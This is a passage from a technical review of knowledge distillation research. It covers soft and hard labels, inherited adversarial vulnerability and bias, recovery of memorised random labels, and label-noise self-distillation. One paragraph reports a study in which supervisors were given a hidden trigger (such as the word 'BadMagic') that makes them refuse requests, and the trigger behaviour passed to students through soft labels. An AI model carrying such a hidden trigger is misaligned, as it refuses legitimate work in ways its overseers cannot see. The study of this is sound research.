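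The table omits thresholded labels because a student can't recover the supervisor's probabilities from any number of them. A student that learns the label "cat" perfectly stays at a distance of 0.28 from the supervisor's probabilities for that photograph, however many times it trains on it. The student might predict less confident probabilities for photographs close to the border between "cat" and "fox", but this depends on how it generalises, and two supervisors with the same borders could still differ in confidence.

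### Thresholded labels from the same supervisor

Cotter, Menon and colleagues (2021), in *Distilling Double Descent*, made the comparison that the speech experiment lacked. They trained a large supervisor on one part of an image dataset, had it label a larger part, and trained students of many sizes on either its soft labels or its thresholded ones. For ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes, the supervisor learned from about 256,000 images and labelled another million. The other datasets were CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes, and SVHN, photographs of house numbers.

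Soft labels produced better students than thresholded labels in all four experiments, two of which used ImageNet with different networks. Each experiment was run only once. Except on CIFAR-10, small students trained on thresholded labels still beat networks of the same size trained on the supervisor's smaller set of true labels, because the benefit of the extra images outweighed the harm from errors in their labels.

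The choice of supervisor could matter more than the choice between soft and hard labels. In one ImageNet experiment, students trained on thresholded labels from the largest supervisor beat students of two smaller supervisors, even when the smaller supervisors provided soft labels. The smaller supervisors had lower cross-entropy on test images than the largest one, so their probabilities were better by that measure.

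Cotter and colleagues also proved a bound that helps explain why thresholding did so little harm. It limits how far the student's error rate can exceed that of the best possible classifier, using three terms:

- a term that shrinks as the student gets more labelled examples
- a term for how poorly the student's class can fit the labels
- the average distance between the supervisor's output and a *margin-preserving* version of the true probabilities

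A version of the true probabilities is margin-preserving if it keeps the same top answer and doesn't reduce that answer's lead over any other. Thresholding meets this definition. For example, it turns true probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 into 1 and 0, which raises the lead from 0.2 to 1. The labels can therefore exaggerate the true probabilities as long as they favour the right answers.

This is reassuring only if the supervisor is accurate. With thresholded labels, the last term is at most twice the share of inputs on which the supervisor's answer differs from the best one. If the answers differ on 2% of inputs, the term adds at most 0.04 to the bound, but if they differ on 40%, it can add 0.8, which makes the bound almost useless.

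The fresh images were also essential. If a supervisor has memorised its training set, its thresholded outputs on those images match the original labels, so the student would learn nothing it couldn't have learned from the dataset. Soft labels can still add information on those images, because the probabilities of the wrong classes differ from image to image.

Softness seems to help most when the student is small. Mandal, Lin and Srikant (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs Hard-Label Training in Neural Networks*, trained tiny networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was greater than 4. A student with four neurons in its hidden layer reached 95.6% accuracy when trained on soft labels and 88.8% when trained on true hard labels. With eight neurons, the gap was less than a point. Removing the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, which are easily confused, also narrowed the gap, to under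 three points for the four-neuron student. The supervisor was right 98.3% of the time, so its thresholded labels would have been nearly the same as the true ones, and most of the difference probably came from softness. Because the supervisor made so few errors, the experiment provides little evidence about wrong labels. Their theory assumes a supervisor that classifies every training example correctly.

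### Traits that came with the labels

In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) looked for similarities between student and supervisor that accuracy would not reveal. They compared students trained on both the true labels and the supervisor's soft labels with independent students trained only on the true labels.

One such trait was vulnerability to particular adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to fool a network. Ojha and colleagues made such images and kept those that fooled a ResNet-50 supervisor. (ResNets are a family of image networks, and the number gives the layers.) These images fooled an independent ResNet-18 44.2% of the time and distilled students between 48% and 52% of the time. Some of those students had been trained to match the supervisor's internal features instead of its probabilities. To check whether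 distillation simply made students easier to fool in general, the researchers repeated the test on another pair of networks, using images designed against an unrelated network. Distilled and independent students then did about equally badly.

The students also inherited a strength, the ability to ignore changes in colour. One supervisor had learned to do this and gave the same answer to an image and a recoloured copy 92.5% of the time. An independent student did so 71.3% of the time, and a student trained on the supervisor's soft labels 82.1%, although it had never seen a recoloured image during training. Two controls suggest that this improvement came from the supervisor. When the supervisor had no colour training, the student's score was considerably lower. Ojha and colleagues also made soft labels without a supervisor, by adding random noise to the true labels. A student trained on these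 was slightly more accurate than an independent one but only marginally better at ignoring colour.

Their explanation uses the supervisor's decision boundary, the border between inputs that get different answers. A probability close to 0.5 usually means that the input lies near this boundary, and a probability close to 1 usually means that it lies far away. Many boundaries can separate the same training examples, but far fewer also lie at the right distance from each one. For a linear student with enough independent examples, only the supervisor's own boundary does. Soft labels can therefore influence the student's answers on inputs outside its training data. In one test, a supervisor learned from both grey and coloured digits, and the student only from grey ones. On coloured digits, the overlap between the student's answers and the supervisor's was 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with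 0.42 for an independent student.

A student can learn a supervisor's bias in the same way. Ojha and colleagues trained a student to classify faces by gender, on images chosen so that it did about equally well across racial groups. Its supervisor was more accurate overall but relatively poor on one group. Distillation raised the student's overall accuracy but helped that group less, so the student became unfair even though its training images had not changed.

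Transfer was weaker between different kinds of network. For example, a transformer's adversarial images fooled its ResNet-18 student no more often than an independent ResNet-18. Some distilled students classified no more accurately than the independent student but were still more vulnerable to their supervisor's adversarial images. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a student's score alone should not count as evidence that distillation succeeded. The early distillation experiments show that a score can also miss what a student has gained. They did not include thresholded labels, so it remains unclear how much of this inheritance depends on the labels being soft.

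### Identical networks that disagree

If soft labels carry so much information, a student with the same architecture as its supervisor should become a near-copy after training on enough of them. In 2021, Stanton and colleagues tested this by training students on soft labels alone, because true labels could make their predictions differ from the supervisor's.

On handwritten digits, a small student network copied its supervisor almost exactly. The supervisor was trained on only 200 images, so it was right just 84% to 86% of the time. The student then trained on the supervisor's soft labels for the 60,000 MNIST training images and up to 700,000 more. With this many labels, the two networks agreed on over 99% of test images. Since the supervisor was wrong on at least 14%, the student must have repeated more than nine in ten of its mistakes.

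The result was different for a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100. Stanton and colleagues added artificial images to the student's training set, and agreement rose as the set grew but stayed below 80%. The student was more accurate than its supervisor when the set was small, and it lost this advantage as agreement increased. When the supervisor was an average of three networks, the student's accuracy rose slightly with agreement, because this supervisor was much better than a single network and the student had more to gain by copying it.

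Their results on film reviews show how many of the supervisor's mistakes the students repeated. The task was to classify each review as positive or negative. Because there were only two possible answers, the reported accuracies and agreement are enough to calculate how many mistakes each student corrected and how many new ones it made.

| Networks in the supervisor | Supervisor's mistakes per 100 reviews | Corrected by the student | New mistakes by the student | Share of mistakes repeated |
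|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.6 | 7.3 | 6.3 | 65% |
| 3 | 18.2 | 4.7 | 5.4 | 74% |
| 5 | 17.8 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 77% |

The student of a single network corrected about a third of its supervisor's mistakes but made almost as many new ones, so it was only one point more accurate. Students of larger groups of networks repeated more of their supervisors' mistakes. One reason may be that averaging several networks gives smoother probabilities, which Stanton and colleagues suggest are easier to match. Another may be that the mistakes left after averaging tend to be on difficult reviews, which a student might well get wrong even without learning the mistake from its supervisor.

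### Why the copies were imperfect

Stanton and colleagues then examined the possible causes. The student had the same architecture as its supervisor, so it had enough capacity to match it. When the supervisor was a group of networks, larger students did not solve the problem either. Moving from a ResNet-20 student to a ResNet-56 raised agreement by only two or three points, and moving to a ResNet-110 improved accuracy but not agreement. Results were similar with a different family of image networks and on ImageNet, where a student agreed with a supervisor of the same architecture on 85.5% of images.

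The student may also have seen too few images, or the wrong ones, to tell the supervisor's function apart from similar functions. Stanton and colleagues tried many ways of altering the training images, with a group of five networks as the supervisor. Blending pairs of images worked best, giving 86% agreement at a temperature of 4, compared with 84.5% for ordinary flips and crops at the same temperature. Students trained to copy a different supervisor often agreed with this one nearly as much, so much of the agreement came from the networks all being fairly accurate.

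They also split CIFAR-100 in half and trained the supervisors on one half. Students given labels for the other half agreed more with their supervisor, but were less accurate, than students given labels for the half it had trained on. This is probably because a ResNet-56 labels nearly all of its own training images correctly, so students seldom see a wrong label there. The supervisor makes mistakes on new images, and students learn from those too. Much of the distillation literature reuses the supervisor's training data, so its results may understate how much students copy when the labels contain many errors.

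The remaining possible explanation was the training process itself. Students often failed to match their supervisor even on the training images, which suggests that the data were not the only problem. When Stanton and colleagues combined rotations, vertical flips and colour changes, agreement on the altered training images fell to 60% for a student with the same architecture as its supervisor. More varied images gave the student more information about its supervisor, but also made the labels harder to fit.

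Stanton and colleagues studied this failure using a ResNet-20 supervisor and a student with the same architecture. After 300 passes through the data, the two agreed on 79% of training images. After 5,000 passes, far more than usual, agreement was 83%. Adam, another common training algorithm, did worse. A perfect solution existed, since the supervisor's own weights would have given zero divergence, so they tried starting the student partway there. Mixing 25% of the supervisor's weights with 75% random ones made little difference, but at 37.5%, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. Starting from the weights the supervisor had before its own training didn't help, and test agreement stayed at 77%.

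They concluded that training gets stuck in a different region of solutions, where the loss is higher and the student's answers differ from the supervisor's. In the earlier calculations, the student reached the best fit its class allowed, so its disagreement with the supervisor had other causes.

### What later studies changed

Ojha and colleagues confirmed in 2022 that distillation hardly raised a student's agreement with its supervisor on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where an independent student already agreed at least 75% of the time. On unfamiliar versions of the images, such as sketches, independent students agreed much less often and distillation raised agreement more. For one pair of networks, agreement on images reduced to their edges rose from 12% to over 30%. Testing only on familiar images can therefore make a student look more independent of its supervisor than it is.

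The link between agreement and accuracy has depended on the setting. Lanzillotta and colleagues varied the amount of data and found that agreement tracked the gain from distillation, although it never reached 100%. This fits the 2021 results for groups of networks, because a student can learn more from a supervisor that has more data than it does. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that distillation brought students closer to their supervisors, but that this closeness was only weakly related to the students' performance. When Burns and colleagues gave large students much weaker supervisors, the larger students agreed less with the supervisors' errors.

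Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, ran the largest test of what students copy, with over 4,000 models for images, sound and text. They compared each student with two controls, a network trained normally from the same starting weights and a student whose soft labels gave every class the same probability. These uninformative labels often produced the largest gains in accuracy, so part of the benefit credited to supervisors may come from the softness of the labels. The apparent conflict with the smoothing results may arise because students and supervisors here had the same training data, and Lanzillotta and colleagues found that a supervisor helps least in that case.

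Students often resembled their supervisors only slightly more than the controls did, and higher temperatures reduced the resemblance. Where the increase in resemblance was substantial, agreement usually rose more on the supervisor's wrong answers than on its right ones. Some of this difference is expected, because accurate networks already agree on most of the inputs they get right. If a control shares 95% of the supervisor's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, distillation can add at most 5 points to the first figure but up to 50 to the second. The extra shared mistakes are still real, though, and may not show up in the student's overall accuracy.

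*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) found both effects in particle physics, where networks classify the sprays of particles produced by collisions. Across 30 pairs of networks, distillation always brought the student's probabilities closer to the supervisor's, and cut the divergence between them by more than half on average. It removed many more mistakes than it added. But in some groups of collisions, a student trained without the supervisor outperformed it, and distillation pulled the student towards the supervisor's mistakes.

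## A student that recovers answers its supervisor memorised

In the early distillation experiments, students could learn both patterns in the data and peculiarities of their supervisor, and it was hard to tell the two apart. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, used data without patterns. They assigned each input a random class and trained a supervisor until it had memorised them all. They then trained a student on the supervisor's soft labels for some of the inputs and tested it on the rest. Because an input contains no information about its class, the student can beat guessing only if the soft labels for some inputs contain information about the supervisor's answers to others.

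Soft labels do contain information about the answers the supervisor memorised. In a small example where the inputs were points on a plane, the student got about 50% of the hidden points right, against about 30% by chance. The result was clearer with 20 classes. A student that saw soft labels for 60% of the points classified 66% of the others correctly, while a student that saw only the classes of the same points got about 6%, roughly chance.

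### Solving for the supervisor's weights

The simplest case is a supervisor with two classes and no hidden layers. Its logit is a weighted sum of the input's d coordinates, and it answers "yes" if the logit is positive. A soft label p reveals the logit, which equals log(p/(1 − p)). A student that knows the input therefore gets one linear equation in the supervisor's d weights from each soft label. Labels on d linearly independent inputs give d equations, and their only solution is the supervisor's weights. The student can then reproduce the supervisor's answer to every input.

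Take d = 2, and suppose that coin tosses label the input (1, 2) "yes", (2, 1) "no" and (1, 1) "yes". A supervisor with weights −2 and 3 has memorised all three, with logits of 4, −1 and 1. The student sees only the first two inputs, with soft labels of 0.982 and 0.269. Converting these back to logits gives

w₁ + 2w₂ = 4

2w₁ + w₂ = −1

and the solution is −2 and 3. The hidden input must then have a logit of 1, so the student answers "yes", although the label came from a coin toss it never saw. A soft label on a yes-or-no question adds only a confidence to the answer, but here that one number is enough.

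From the thresholded labels "yes" and "no", the student learns only that w₁ + 2w₂ is positive and 2w₁ + w₂ is negative. Weights of −2 and 3 satisfy both inequalities, but so do −3 and 2, which give the hidden input a logit of −1 and the answer "no". More thresholded labels would narrow the range of possible weights but wouldn't help much with the hidden answers, because if the supervisor could have memorised either answer to a hidden input equally well, the labels on the other inputs fit both.

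Sampled labels can work if there are enough of them. A thousand draws for each of the two inputs would estimate the logits 4 and −1 with standard errors of about 0.24 and 0.07, easily accurate enough to get the hidden answer right. A single draw for each would give the student very little information.

### When recovery is possible

If the supervisor has memorised n inputs and the student sees a fraction ρ of them, the student needs ρn to be at least d to recover every answer, so n/d must be at least 1/ρ. The number of inputs the supervisor can memorise is also limited, because by a 1965 theorem of Thomas Cover, a large linear classifier can fit random yes-or-no labels on at most about 2d inputs. The student can therefore recover every memorised answer only if n/d lies between 1/ρ and 2, so it must see more than half of the memorised inputs.

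For a supervisor with 1,600 weights and a student that sees 80% of the list, the thresholds give three regimes:

| Inputs in the list | Inputs the student sees | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 1,280 | Too few equations, so the student recovers only some hidden answers |
| 2,400 | 1,920 | The student recovers the weights and every hidden answer |
| 4,000 | 3,200 | The student recovers the weights, but the supervisor has not memorised the whole list |

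Behrens and Zdeborová simulated this case and found thresholds close to the theory. The student passed 99% accuracy on hidden inputs at n/d of about 1.26, compared with a predicted 1.25. The supervisor could no longer memorise the answers above about 1.96.

With too few equations, the student learns the supervisor's weights only in the directions that its inputs cover. This can still raise its accuracy on hidden inputs above chance, because those inputs partly overlap with the ones it has seen. When the list is short compared with d, random inputs are nearly at right angles to each other. The supervisor can then store each answer almost separately, so the logits for one input contain little information about the other answers.

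In the last row of the table, the student copies its supervisor perfectly, so it repeats all of the supervisor's mistakes, including those on inputs the student has never seen.

More classes make recovery easier because the student needs a smaller share of the list. With c classes, a soft label gives c − 1 equations instead of one, but the number of unknown weights grows in the same proportion, so about d inputs are still enough. In the experiments, the number of inputs the supervisor could memorise grew roughly in proportion to c/log c, so it was about five times larger with 100 classes than with 10.

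### A sudden jump in networks with a hidden layer

A hidden layer makes the equations nonlinear. Behrens and Zdeborová gave the supervisor and the student 500 hidden units each, and used inputs with 1,000 coordinates, divided into 100 classes. When the supervisor had memorised 25,000 inputs, the student fitted all the soft labels it saw, and its accuracy on the memorised inputs it had not seen rose steadily with the share it had seen.

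When the supervisor had memorised 100,000 inputs, a student trained on a small share of them did worse on the hidden inputs than a student trained on the same share of the shorter list. As the share grew, the student also began to get its training inputs wrong, because it could no longer memorise so many soft labels. At an even larger share, its accuracy on both training and hidden inputs jumped to 100%.

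The jump also happened within a single training run. Early in training, a student that saw 65% of the 100,000 inputs had different accuracies on seen and hidden inputs, and then both rose together to 100%. To find out what it had learned before the jump, the researchers trained another student on shuffled soft labels. Each input received the soft label of a different input from the same class, so the top answer stayed correct but the other probabilities came from another input. Just before the jump, the normal student's accuracy on its training inputs was close to the shuffled student's. The normal student seems to have first memorised individual soft labels and only later found weights that reproduce the supervisor's whole function.

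Counting equations does not predict when this happens. These networks have about 550,000 weights, and half of the 25,000 inputs already supply more than 1.2 million equations, yet hidden accuracy there was still climbing. Gradient descent can settle on weights that fit the soft labels but differ from the supervisor's elsewhere. (Image classifiers that shared their supervisor's architecture also got stuck short of an exact copy.)

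Behrens and Zdeborová then tried GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, replacing its usual output with a classifier. The supervisor memorised 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each labelled with a random class out of 1,000. Students with the same pretrained architecture fitted about 99.5% of the sequences they saw.

| Share of sequences seen | Accuracy on hidden sequences | Hidden answers recovered |
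|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21.3% | about 1,020 of 4,800 |
| 50% | 52.4% | about 1,570 of 3,000 |
| 80% | 65.2% | about 780 of 1,200 |

Guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. But no GPT-2 student fully recovered its supervisor, even after the researchers tried several other settings.

### What temperature changes

In the linear calculation, temperature makes no difference to a student that knows its value, because it only divides every logit by the same number, but it matters a great deal to a student that learns by gradient descent. If a supervisor's logits for four classes are 10, 4, 2 and 0, then at a temperature of 10 the probabilities are about 0.42, 0.23, 0.19 and 0.16, and a student has to get all four right to minimise its loss. At a temperature of 1, the top answer has 0.997 and the other three share the remaining 0.003, so a student that gives the top answer nearly all the probability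 gets almost no gradient for learning the order of the rest. At 0.1, the second probability is below 10⁻²⁵, and the label is in practice thresholded. Very high temperatures also destroy the information, because all the probabilities become nearly equal.

Behrens and Zdeborová describe temperature as shifting the student's objective between learning the supervisor's function and learning the right class. To test which is better when the data follow a real rule, they used modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum of two numbers by a fixed number. Small transformers often memorise the training sums and learn the rule much later, a delay known as grokking. The researchers stopped training supervisors at three points, when the models could solve almost no new sums, a few, or nearly all.

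At a temperature of 10, students of the early supervisors copied their flawed behaviour and failed to find the rule. In a repeat with small networks of two hidden layers, these students did better on sums that the supervisor had memorised than on sums that neither model had seen, so the soft labels had passed on memorised answers without the arithmetic. At a temperature of 0.1, the point at which the supervisor had stopped training no longer mattered, and a student could surpass its supervisor. The supervisor had memorised the right answers to its own training sums, so the low temperature made its labels close to the true ones.

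A high temperature helped when the supervisor had already learned the rule. A student that saw only 30% of the supervisor's sums at a temperature of 10 could solve new sums after a few passes through the data. Another student saw a larger share at a lower temperature and went through the same long delay as the supervisor had. Soft labels at a high temperature transfer the supervisor's way of answering, so they save the student work if the supervisor has learned the rule, but prevent the student from finding it if the supervisor has only memorised answers.

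### Taking away the small probabilities

The student needed even the smallest probabilities in a soft label to recover the supervisor fully. In the networks with 100 classes, Behrens and Zdeborová set the lowest 1, 10 or 50 probabilities in every label to zero. Where the student would otherwise have recovered the supervisor, zeroing a single probability did serious damage, and accuracy fell quickly as more were zeroed. They suggest that keeping only the largest probabilities, a common way to save storage, may prevent this kind of transfer.

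Part of the damage may come from the zeros themselves. When a label gives a class zero probability, cross-entropy is lowest if the student does the same, which corresponds to a logit of minus infinity. Each zero therefore adds a false equation as well as removing a true one. Leaving those classes out of the loss would separate the two effects.

Two other tests examined where the student got its information about one class. When the researchers removed every input of that class from the student's training data but kept the class's probability in the other labels, the student still classified hidden inputs of the class well. When they kept the inputs but set the class's probability to zero in the labels of all other classes, accuracy on the class collapsed, while other classes were hardly affected. The student that recognised a handwritten 3 without seeing one had also relied on small probabilities,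 but some digits look like a 3. Random classes don't resemble each other, and are connected only because one set of weights has to produce all the answers. *Knowledge Distillation for Random Data* (Behrens, 2025), an earlier workshop paper, concludes that a network's memory is more than a table of separate entries. It found the same leakage with randomised real-world data, and also when students learned from similarities between the supervisor's internal representations.

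All of this evidence comes from controlled settings. The labels were random or followed a simple arithmetic rule, and most students had the same architecture and size as their supervisor. The linear argument requires the two to match, because the student solves for the supervisor's own weights. In the networks with one hidden layer, students with between 100 and 2,000 hidden units did recover some answers from a supervisor with 500, and students smaller than the supervisor did best. But no experiment trained a much larger student on a weak supervisor's labels, and many used temperatures of 10 or 20, well above those in the later language-model studies.

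### Memorised text in language models

When the memorised material was ordinary text, students picked up less of it from soft labels than from hard ones. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter supervisor on a million web texts and distilled it into 1.4-billion-parameter students. They counted a text as memorised if a model, given the text's first 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly. One student learned from soft labels at a temperature of 2. Another learned from thresholded hard labels, which were continuations in which the supervisor chose its most probable token at every step.

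The supervisor had memorised 1,955 texts that an ordinary model of the student's size had not. The student trained on soft labels memorised 18 of these (0.9%), while the student trained on thresholded labels memorised 50. Higher temperatures also reduced memorisation, the opposite of what one might expect from the random-label experiments.

The two results are compatible because the tests differ. The language-model students trained on the same texts as the supervisor, or on its continuations of them. A supervisor that always chooses the top token when continuing a memorised text reproduces it, so the student trains on a direct copy. Soft labels give other tokens more probability, especially at a higher temperature. Borkar and colleagues suggest that a small student which cannot match its supervisor's certainty learns a flatter distribution. A slight loss of accuracy is enough to fail their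 test, since a model with an independent 95% chance of getting each token right would get 50 in a row right only 8% of the time.

They came closest to testing on hidden material when they removed the 706 texts that a student had memorised and repeated the distillation. The new student memorised only four texts, none of which the first had memorised. The paper does not make clear whether the new test included the removed texts. If it did, the soft labels on the remaining texts leaked almost nothing about the removed ones.

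A student can also fail to learn facts because its supervisor is uncertain about them. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) sorted factual tokens by how uncertain a supervisor with 7 billion parameters was about them. When uncertainty was high, the supervisor gave the correct token less probability, so the student was trained less strongly to predict it and recalled fewer of those facts than a model trained on the text itself.

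Leakage of test answers has also been small in ordinary classification. In *Knowledge Distillation as Decontamination?*, Luo, Vázquez and colleagues (2026) trained supervisors on the test data of eight benchmarks and looked for inflated scores in students that had never seen that data. The inflation was statistically significant on only two benchmarks. It grew when they made the training data less similar to the test data, perhaps because the students could then learn less of the task from their own examples.

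Behaviour that rarely appears in a supervisor's answers is a closer match to the hidden random labels. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained supervisors to refuse any request that contained a trigger, then distilled them into students using data with no triggered refusals. Students that learned from probabilities refused an average of 20.5% of triggered requests, compared with 1.7% for students that learned from sampled text and 2.2% before distillation. The highest rate was 85.5%, for a trigger made of common words from the training data. When the trigger was the invented word "BadMagic", the same student still refused 41.5% of the time, compared with 2.5% after training on sampled text.

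Knowledge of a benchmark passed through both kinds of label. When supervisors had trained on questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, their students gained an average of 4.8 points from unrelated instruction data, whether they saw probabilities or sampled answers. In a control on one of the four students, the same instructions produced no gain when the supervisor had not trained on GPQA. Mansurov and colleagues ran most settings only once, so the small benchmark gains are less certain than the large difference in refusals. Their soft labels contained only the 1,000 most probable tokens, so truncated probabilities can pass on a behaviour even if they cannot reproduce the supervisor exactly.

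Real supervisors learn general rules and isolated facts from the same data. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) analyse a single learner that does both. A linear rule sets most of its training labels, and coin tosses set the rest, which stand for facts it has to memorise. They find that the settings that best recover the rule can make a simple model worse at recalling the facts, while deeper networks largely avoid this conflict. During training, the learner cannot tell these facts from mislabelled examples, because half of the coin tosses contradict the rule and nothing marks them as exceptions.

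## Supervisors trained on noisy labels

In self-distillation, the student has the same architecture as its supervisor and usually the same training inputs. Researchers who study label noise first replace some of the labels in the supervisor's training data with wrong ones, so they know where its mistakes come from. If the student corrects many of these mistakes, the reason must be the labels it received, because it has no more capacity or data than its supervisor.

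### Averaging labels over similar inputs

*Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* (Das and Sanghavi, 2023) analyses soft labels for yes-or-no questions. *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise* (Jeong and Chung, 2024) does the same for any number of classes. In both analyses, the models share fixed features and train only a last layer, with a penalty on large weights. Both assume that all inputs of one class are equally similar to each other, and less similar to inputs of other classes.

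With a linear approximation of the step from logits to probabilities, Jeong and Chung show that the supervisor's output on a training input is a weighted average of

- the label the dataset gives that input
- the average label of all inputs in its true class
- equal probabilities for every class

A student trained on these soft outputs averages them again. If the input's own label has weight a in the supervisor's output, it has weight a² in the student's output and a³ in the output of a second student trained on the first student's outputs. The combined weight of the first two components falls from b to b² to b³. Because a is smaller than b, the input's own label loses influence faster than the class average.

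Suppose 40% of the labels on a yes-or-no task are wrong, a is 0.3 and b is 0.9. If an input's label is right, the supervisor's probability for the right answer is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.71. If the label is wrong, the 0.3 term is missing and the probability is 0.41.

| Model | Right answer's probability, correctly labelled input | Right answer's probability, mislabelled input | Noise the model can tolerate |
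|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 0.71 | 0.41 | 25% |
| First student | 0.62 | 0.53 | 44% |
| Second student | 0.58 | 0.56 | 48% |
| Ninth student | 0.53 | 0.53 | almost 50% |

The supervisor repeats every wrong label, and the first student overrides them all. The last column comes from Jeong and Chung's condition for perfect accuracy after t rounds of training, where the supervisor is round 1. In every class, the share of right labels must exceed the share of any one wrong label by more than

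1/((b/a)ᵗ − 1).

Here b/a is 3, so the margin is 0.5 for the supervisor and 0.125 for the first student. With more classes, the models can tolerate more noise if the wrong labels are spread evenly, because the true class only has to be more common than each of the others. With ten classes, the true class remains the most common label until 90% of the labels are wrong.

Thresholded labels would not help in this example, because thresholding the outputs of a supervisor that has memorised its training set only reproduces the dataset's noisy labels.

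Das and Sanghavi prove their result without the linear approximation, by bounding its error. For one penalty strength, they show that when between 37.5% and 46.1% of the labels are wrong, the supervisor is right only on the correctly labelled inputs, while the student is right on every input. When few enough labels are wrong, the supervisor is already right on every input, and when very close to 50% are wrong, neither model corrects the wrong labels.

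They also trained last layers on features from a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet. The table shows the student's gain in test accuracy over its supervisor, in percentage points, when wrong labels were drawn at random.

| Wrong labels | Caltech-256 (objects) | CIFAR-100 | Food-101 (dishes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.04 | −0.23 | −0.37 |
| 10% | 2.51 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 1.34 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 8.54 | 2.11 | 1.12 |

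The gains grew with the noise on all three datasets. On CIFAR-100, they were larger when the wrong labels came from similar classes, such as a trout labeled "shark", and these gains reached 4.2 points at 50% noise. When no labels were wrong, self-distillation slightly reduced accuracy.

### When averaging spoils correct answers

Each round also makes the student less sure of answers that were already right. In the worked example, the probability it gives the right answer on correctly labelled inputs falls from 0.71 to 0.53 over ten rounds. The right answer always keeps a small lead in the calculation, but that lead is easy to lose with real classes, which are less uniform. With 70% of the CIFAR-100 labels wrong, Jeong and Chung found that one round of self-distillation raised accuracy from 51.2% to 52.9%, and two more rounds did not raise it further.

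Das and Sanghavi find a similar trade-off in linear regression. As the student puts more weight on the supervisor's outputs and less on the original labels, random noise affects it less, but it underestimates the true signal more.

Averaging does the most damage when most labels are wrong. Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026) prove in *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* that if more than half of the labels on a yes-or-no task are wrong and the penalty is strong, the student gets every answer wrong, even where the label was right. Too strong a penalty can also make a student very inaccurate when most labels are right. In one of their CIFAR-100 tests, with 20% of the labels wrong and the strongest penalty, the supervisor scored 35.9% and its student 2.3%.

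Jeong and Chung propose a different label for very noisy data with many classes. They keep the supervisor's two most probable answers, give each a probability of one half, and discard the rest. As long as the true class is the most common label among its inputs, the supervisor at worst ranks an input's wrong label first and the right answer second. The right answer is therefore in the new label of every input in its class, while each wrong answer is in only some of them.

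When 85% of the CIFAR-100 labels were wrong, the supervisor scored 35.3%. Students reached 38.4% after three rounds of ordinary self-distillation and 42.2% after one round with top-two labels. At 70% noise, top-two labels did slightly worse than ordinary soft ones. Top-two labels would be useless for a yes-or-no question, because every label would be half "yes" and half "no".

### Retraining on thresholded labels

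Thresholded labels can help if the supervisor already predicts the correct class for some of the mislabeled inputs in its own training data. *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (Das, Dhillon and colleagues, 2025) studies such a case, with two classes separated by a gap and labels that are each wrong with the same probability p, below one half. Unlike in the soft-label analyses, inputs in the same class differ in their distance from the boundary. A supervisor trained on the noisy labels usually classifies the distant inputs correctly, even if their labels were wrong, and makes most of its mistakes near the boundary. Its thresholded answers can therefore be more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

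One simulation used a linear classifier trained on 300 inputs with 50 coordinates each, where 40% of the labels were wrong. With a wide gap between the classes, retraining the classifier on its thresholded answers raised test accuracy from 89% to 97.7%. With a narrower gap, test accuracy was 68% before and after retraining.

They prove that retraining increases accuracy on new inputs if the noise rate p is close enough to 50% and the number of training examples lies within a certain range. For inputs with d coordinates, and ignoring constants, the range runs from d/(1 − 2p)² times a logarithmic factor to d²/(1 − 2p)². Raising the noise from 40% to 45% roughly quadruples both limits. The lower limit exists because the supervisor's answers are worth learning from only once it is more accurate than its labels. The upper limit may be a by-product of the proof.

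The benefit grows with the noise because, in the bounds, noise slows the decline of the supervisor's error more than the student's. The supervisor's error shrinks exponentially at a rate proportional to (1 − 2p)², and the main term in the student's error shrinks exponentially at a rate proportional to 1 − 2p. At 45% noise (p = 0.45), these factors are 0.01 and 0.1.

### Keeping only the labels that agree

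Das and colleagues also tried retraining only on examples where the supervisor's answer matched the dataset's label. They applied this to label privacy, where a company protects people's data by randomly changing some labels before training, and stronger privacy requires changing more of them.

| Dataset | Dataset's labels that are right | Supervisor | Student, all thresholded labels | Student, matching labels only |
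|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 33% | 57.8% | 60.1% | 63.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22% | 23.5% | 24.4% | 30.0% |
| AG News (articles in four categories) | about 35% | 69.2% | 75.6% | 81.0% |

On CIFAR-100, the supervisor's answers matched only 11% of the labels, but 76% of the matching labels were right. The student did better with that ninth of the data because its labels were much cleaner.

Matching works because two wrong labels are seldom the same when there are many classes. If the supervisor's mistakes were unrelated to the dataset's and both were spread evenly over 99 wrong classes, about 90% of the matching labels would be right. The actual figure was lower, probably in part because the supervisor had trained on the dataset's labels and learned some of their errors.

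Matching uses the supervisor only to decide which examples to drop, so it never corrects a label. Retraining on all the thresholded answers does correct labels, but it also introduces the supervisor's mistakes. Matching beat the common alternative of keeping the examples on which the supervisor was most confident, and it helped with errors made by human annotators. However, the theorem does not cover matching, and it assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong.

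### How sharp the best labels are

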